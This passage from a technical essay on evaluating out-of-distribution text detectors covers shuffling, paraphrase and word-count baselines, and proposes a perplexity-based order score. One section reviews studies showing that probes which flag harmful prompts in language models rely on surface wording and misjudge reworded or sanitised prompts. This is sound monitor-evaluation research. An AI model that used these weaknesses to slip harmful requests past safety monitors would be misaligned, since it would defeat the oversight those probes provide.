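They also balanced the set. They used one text-only model to score captions for grammar and another to score them for plausibility, then calculated how much higher the true caption in each pair scored than the false one. If the true caption was more grammatical by some margin in 50 pairs, they kept about 50 pairs in which the false one was more grammatical by the same margin. After balancing, both models picked the true caption in between 49% and 50% of pairs, which is about chance.

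But the balancing guarantees that result only for those two models. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tried other text-only models on the same captions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | All types of false caption | False captions with an added object |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar model used for balancing | 52.7 | 46.2 |
| Related model trained on paraphrased questions | 68.5 | 96.6 |
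| Flan-T5-XL, a general language model | 79.5 | 97.2 |
| Captioning model fine-tuned on the same photo collection, without the photo | 82.4 | 97.8 |
| LLaMA-13B, total log-probability | 70.9 | 92.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, log-probability per token | 52.5 | 16.3 |
| CLIP, with the photo | 72.9 | 77.2 |

The LLaMA rows come from a single model. Adding an object makes a caption longer, which lowers its total log-probability, so the total was usually higher for the true caption. The average per token, which perplexity measures, was higher for the false caption 84% of the time. A set that looks balanced on average can therefore still contain a strong clue, and that clue can favour either caption.

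Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same kind of source, either all human or all generated. Matching the sources matters even more for OOD detection, because a caption written by ChatGPT is outside the distribution of human captions. The captioning model that scored 82.4% was arguably acting as an OOD detector. If a researcher uses a language model to write headlines on new subjects, the same model should also rewrite the headlines on familiar subjects. Otherwise a detector could separate the two sets by writing style.

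### Fluent nonsense

Another way to separate grammar from meaning is to keep a sentence's grammatical pattern and replace its content words. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, did this to test whether language models answer partly by recognising the pattern. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 sentences that link pairs of names, such as Paris and France, and the models had to supply the second name. Sentences on each topic, such as countries or musical genres, followed their own sequence of parts of speech.

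The table gives the share of correct answers when the pattern matched the kind of fact.

| Version of the sentence | 1B parameters | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms, same pattern | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Opposites, same pattern | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Random words, same pattern | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Reworded, different pattern | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

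Replacing linking words with their opposites made almost no difference. Using the pattern from a different kind of fact, however, lowered the largest model's score on the original wording from 0.94 to 0.40. The answers evidently depended much more on the pattern than on the meaning of the linking words.

There are two reasons for caution. The training sentences were deliberately vague, like "Paris has a fundamental association with France", so they had little meaning for an opposite to reverse. The paper's opening example, in which a model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is also not typical, because random words usually stopped the models from answering correctly.

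That question also shows that matching parts of speech isn't enough to produce fluent nonsense. Shaib and colleagues call the random-word version "disfluent". A better set for OOD detectors would contain grammatical but absurd headlines, such as "Senate knits budget puddle after all-night debate" (an invented example).

The replacement words should come from other headlines in the same class, to keep the vocabulary familiar. In a politics class, "Budget elects senator after all-night tariff" would qualify, but a headline with "knits" or "puddle" would not. These headlines would resemble the pooled-word headlines of Baran and colleagues but would be grammatical. A detector that flags the pooled-word version far more often than the grammatical version must be responding to word order, since both versions use the same pool of words and neither makes sense.

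### Word counts as a baseline

A word-count baseline measures how accurately a classifier can perform on a test using vocabulary alone. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used one to examine probes, small classifiers trained to flag harmful prompts from a language model's internal state. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the collections used in training. Naive Bayes classifiers that only counted words or short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

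This comparison doesn't show that the probes also relied on words, because two methods can get similar scores for different reasons. The harmful and harmless prompts came from separate collections, so they probably differed in format and phrasing as well as in harm, and almost any method could have separated them.

The paper's cleaned prompts are more informative. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something harmless and kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The right answer for every cleaned prompt is "harmless", but the probes gave it for only 8% to 37% of them. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. (The paper's caption for the cleaned results describes the probes as accurate on them, but the figures make sense only on the reading given here.)

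The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". They evidently responded to individual words as well as to phrasing. Word counts alone would not have shown the effect of phrasing.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it needs an action such as a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three parts are right, so guessing would succeed one time in eight. The researchers also wrote 220 queries with misleading wording. One states how many cables appear in a report titled "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The title suggests a check of live inventory, but the answer is already in the query.

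| Method | Accuracy on 920 ordinary queries | Accuracy on 220 misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four language models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Counts of words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes beat the best baseline by 20 to 24 points on the misleading queries, but by only seven to nine on ordinary ones. The ordinary queries alone could suggest that the probes detected little beyond vocabulary. The probes' own scores fell by at least 30 points on the misleading queries, so wording affected them too.

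The misleading set may favour the probes somewhat. GPT-5 wrote the queries, and the researchers kept only those that passed a review in which another language model labelled them without seeing the intended labels. This review would have tended to remove queries that confuse language models in general.

The two studies used different tasks, so their results do not contradict each other. The design of the training data probably also matters, because a probe is likely to learn whatever separates its training sets most easily. Half of Choo and colleagues' training queries came from scenarios that appeared eight times, once for each combination of needs, so the subject of a query was little help in predicting its labels. Wang and colleagues trained on harmful and harmless prompts from different sources, so many superficial differences could help a probe tell them apart.

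David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make harmful-prompt probes work better on unfamiliar sources. They used 13 collections and always tested on one left out of training. They followed each prompt with a short instruction for the language model to classify it, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. Average AUROC rose by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model, whose AUROC was already near the maximum.

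Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement doesn't depend on words about attacks in the instruction. But the probe could still be responding to alarming words in the prompt itself, and David and Fomin don't claim that it detects actual harmfulness. Their practice of leaving out a whole source is worth copying because it removes clues specific to one collection.

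A word-count baseline is easiest to interpret on shuffled text, where its AUROC is always 50%. An OOD detector whose AUROC reliably differs from 50% on that text must be sensitive to word order. On text about new subjects, the baseline can score high, as it did in Jang and Lukasiewicz's experiments. A detector that only matches the baseline there gives no evidence of using anything beyond vocabulary.

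### Rewording that keeps the meaning

A detector that responds to meaning should give similar scores to two sentences that say the same thing. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested a similar property in probes that predict whether a statement is true. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, translation into French and Spanish, and the clause order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have." They also negated statements, which reverses the correct answer but keeps the grammar normal.

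The researchers trained new probes for each altered version. A drop in performance therefore had to mean that the model's internal features separated true from false statements less well, not that a probe was tested on a format it wasn't trained on.

On simple, unaltered statements, the probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of at least 96%. The AUROC fell as typos, punctuation and Yoda-style word order raised perplexity. The same trend appeared on all four datasets and for most of the models. Its steepness is uncertain because the paper gives slopes of both −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, type of probe and dataset.

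Translation and negation didn't fit the trend. Translation lowered AUROC more than the other changes but barely affected perplexity, while negation affected neither. Translation errors may explain part of the translation result. Even so, perplexity can't fully measure how a sentence's form affects a model's features.

These results make it risky to assume that a detector based on internal features will treat a reworded headline like the original. They come from truthfulness probes, though, so they don't show how an OOD score would change.

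Sentences in Yoda's word order are a particularly useful control for shuffling. They keep the meaning and almost all the words of the original, and they are still grammatical, but their word order is rare. If a detector flags them as often as fully shuffled sentences, unusual order alone is probably enough to trigger it.

Replacing the vocabulary is harder. Haller and colleagues avoided free paraphrase because it is hard to automate while keeping the meaning and making the text unfamiliar enough. A language model can write the paraphrases, as GPT-4o did for Wang and colleagues, but people should check at least a sample. If a paraphrase changes the story, a detector that correctly flags the change would be marked wrong.

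### A crossed design

One experiment can combine these controls. Four sets of headlines cover familiar and new subjects, each with the words in their original order and scrambled. These headlines should all come from the same newspaper and have similar lengths. A fifth set contains reworded versions of familiar headlines, and a sixth contains fluent nonsense made from familiar words.

| Comparison | What it tests | AUROC of a word-count detector |
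|---|---|---|
| Familiar intact and familiar scrambled | whether word order affects the score | exactly 50% |
| Familiar intact and new intact | whether the detector catches new subjects | often high |
| Familiar scrambled and new intact | which of the two looks more foreign | often high, with the new subjects more foreign |
| New intact and new scrambled | whether word order also matters on new subjects | exactly 50% |
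| Familiar intact and familiar reworded | whether unfamiliar wording is enough to trigger the detector | high if the new words are rare |
| Familiar intact and fluent nonsense | whether the detector catches nonsense with normal grammar | near 50% |

A detector that flags scrambled headlines but accepts fluent nonsense is probably responding to grammar. One that flags both is responding to something besides grammar, but that may be odd word combinations such as "budget elects" rather than meaning.

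Baran and colleagues' benchmark had the first four sets, with pooled words in place of shuffled ones, but it did not directly compare scrambled familiar headlines with intact new ones. That comparison should be required, because its result can't be worked out from the others. Suppose half the familiar headlines score 0.9 and half score 0.4, while every scrambled headline scores 0.8 and every new one scores 0.6. Both sets then have an AUROC of 50% against the familiar headlines, even though the detector rates every scrambled headline as more in-domain than every new one. The direct comparison uses existing scores, so it needs no extra runs of the detector.

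Every scrambled headline has an intact original, so researchers can report how often scrambling lowers the detector's score. If the score falls in 95% of pairs but AUROC is only 58%, word order clearly affects the detector, though too weakly to be of much practical use.

Researchers who balance the sets for fluency should use a model that is not part of any detector they plan to test. Balancing on perplexity and then testing a perplexity detector would produce an AUROC near 50% however good the detector is. The sets also need to be reasonably large. With 500 headlines in each, an AUROC near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

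*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* calls for researchers to define explicitly what counts as OOD when they evaluate detectors. With this design, a company would have to decide in advance which sets to flag. A document-processing business would presumably want to flag everything except the intact and reworded familiar texts.

### Comparing a text with its own shuffles

The controls also suggest a way to build a detector. Perplexity mixes the effects of unusual words and unusual order, but shuffling a text changes only the order. Comparing a text's perplexity with that of its own shuffles should therefore remove much of the effect of vocabulary:

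order score = ln(perplexity of the shuffled text / perplexity of the text)

In practice, a detector would average this over several random shuffles. A high score means the original order is much more predictable than a random one. A text that is already scrambled should score about zero, because shuffling it again makes it no less predictable on average.

The next table reuses the invented perplexities from the earlier example of an ordinary headline, its scrambled version and a headline on a new subject. It also includes an invented subject score from 0 to 1, which is higher for more familiar subjects. In practice, this score could come from a topic classifier or nearest-neighbour distance.

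| Headline | Perplexity | Perplexity after shuffling | Order score | Subject score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject, intact | 6.3 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 0.9 | process automatically |
| Familiar subject, scrambled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.8 | scan again |
| New subject, intact | 20 | 1,500 | 4.3 | 0.2 | send to an expert |

With a threshold of 2 for order and 0.5 for subject, the detector would sort all three correctly. If it used only the order score, it would accept the headline on a new subject, since 4.3 is close to 5.1, and if it used only the subject score, it would accept the scrambled one. A topic classifier's insensitivity to word order is a weakness when the classifier is used alone, but it helps here because a scrambled headline on a familiar subject still gets a high subject score.

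The order scores are plausible for intact text. Mohammadi and colleagues' average perplexities for intact and shuffled passages would give a score of 3.9, although individual passages could vary a lot.

No one appears to have tested this pair of scores for OOD detection. The closest precedent is *Luminol-AIDetect*, which uses the same log-ratio as one of five features for recognising machine-written text. It also has an optional rule that rejects a text as neither human nor machine-written when a feature's value is very improbable for both. But it shuffles whole sentences, which is too mild a change for this purpose. Intact articles would have an order score of only 0.25, based on the average perplexities reported for human-written news.

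There is more evidence on likelihood ratios, such as the one Ren and colleagues used on bacterial genomes, than on the order score. Those ratios need a second model, whereas the order score needs only one model because it corrupts the input instead.

Gangal and colleagues trained their background models on text with half the words replaced, then ran tests on two datasets, neither of which included scrambled text. On one dataset, made up of requests to a digital assistant, the likelihood ratio raised AUROC from 81.7% to between 90.0% and 94.0%, depending on how they chose the replacement words. On the other, likelihood alone already reached 95.4%, and the ratio gave between 93.6% and 96.4%.

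The two-score detector could wrongly flag intact texts whose word order matters little. An address, an ingredient list or the column headings of an invoice may be almost as predictable after shuffling, so its order score would be close to zero. A document-processing company receives many such texts and would rescan good pages. Headlines have a similar problem because a random shuffle can leave much of a short phrase intact. Averaging over 20 shuffles would reduce the noise from the shuffling, but not the noise in the perplexity of the original.

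Partial scrambling is also hard to detect. When scanning software reads across two columns, it leaves runs of several words in the right order. If that lowered the order score from 5.1 to 3, the page would still pass a threshold of 2.

A ratio can also cancel a useful signal. Zhang found that plain likelihood beat the ratio between a fine-tuned and a pretrained model on two collections of spam. Zhang attributes this to the misspelled words that spam often contains, which violate the method's assumption that OOD text looks like ordinary language. The order score could similarly miss this signal, because unusual spellings raise the perplexity of both a text and its shuffles.

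Fluent nonsense might pass both thresholds. If "Budget elects senator after all-night tariff" had a perplexity of 300 and its shuffles had 3,000, its order score would be 2.3, and its political vocabulary would give it a high subject score. The company could use plain perplexity as a third score, since 300 is far above the ordinary headline's 6.3. It would then also flag some genuine headlines with rare names or surprising news, and it would have to test real headlines to find out how many.
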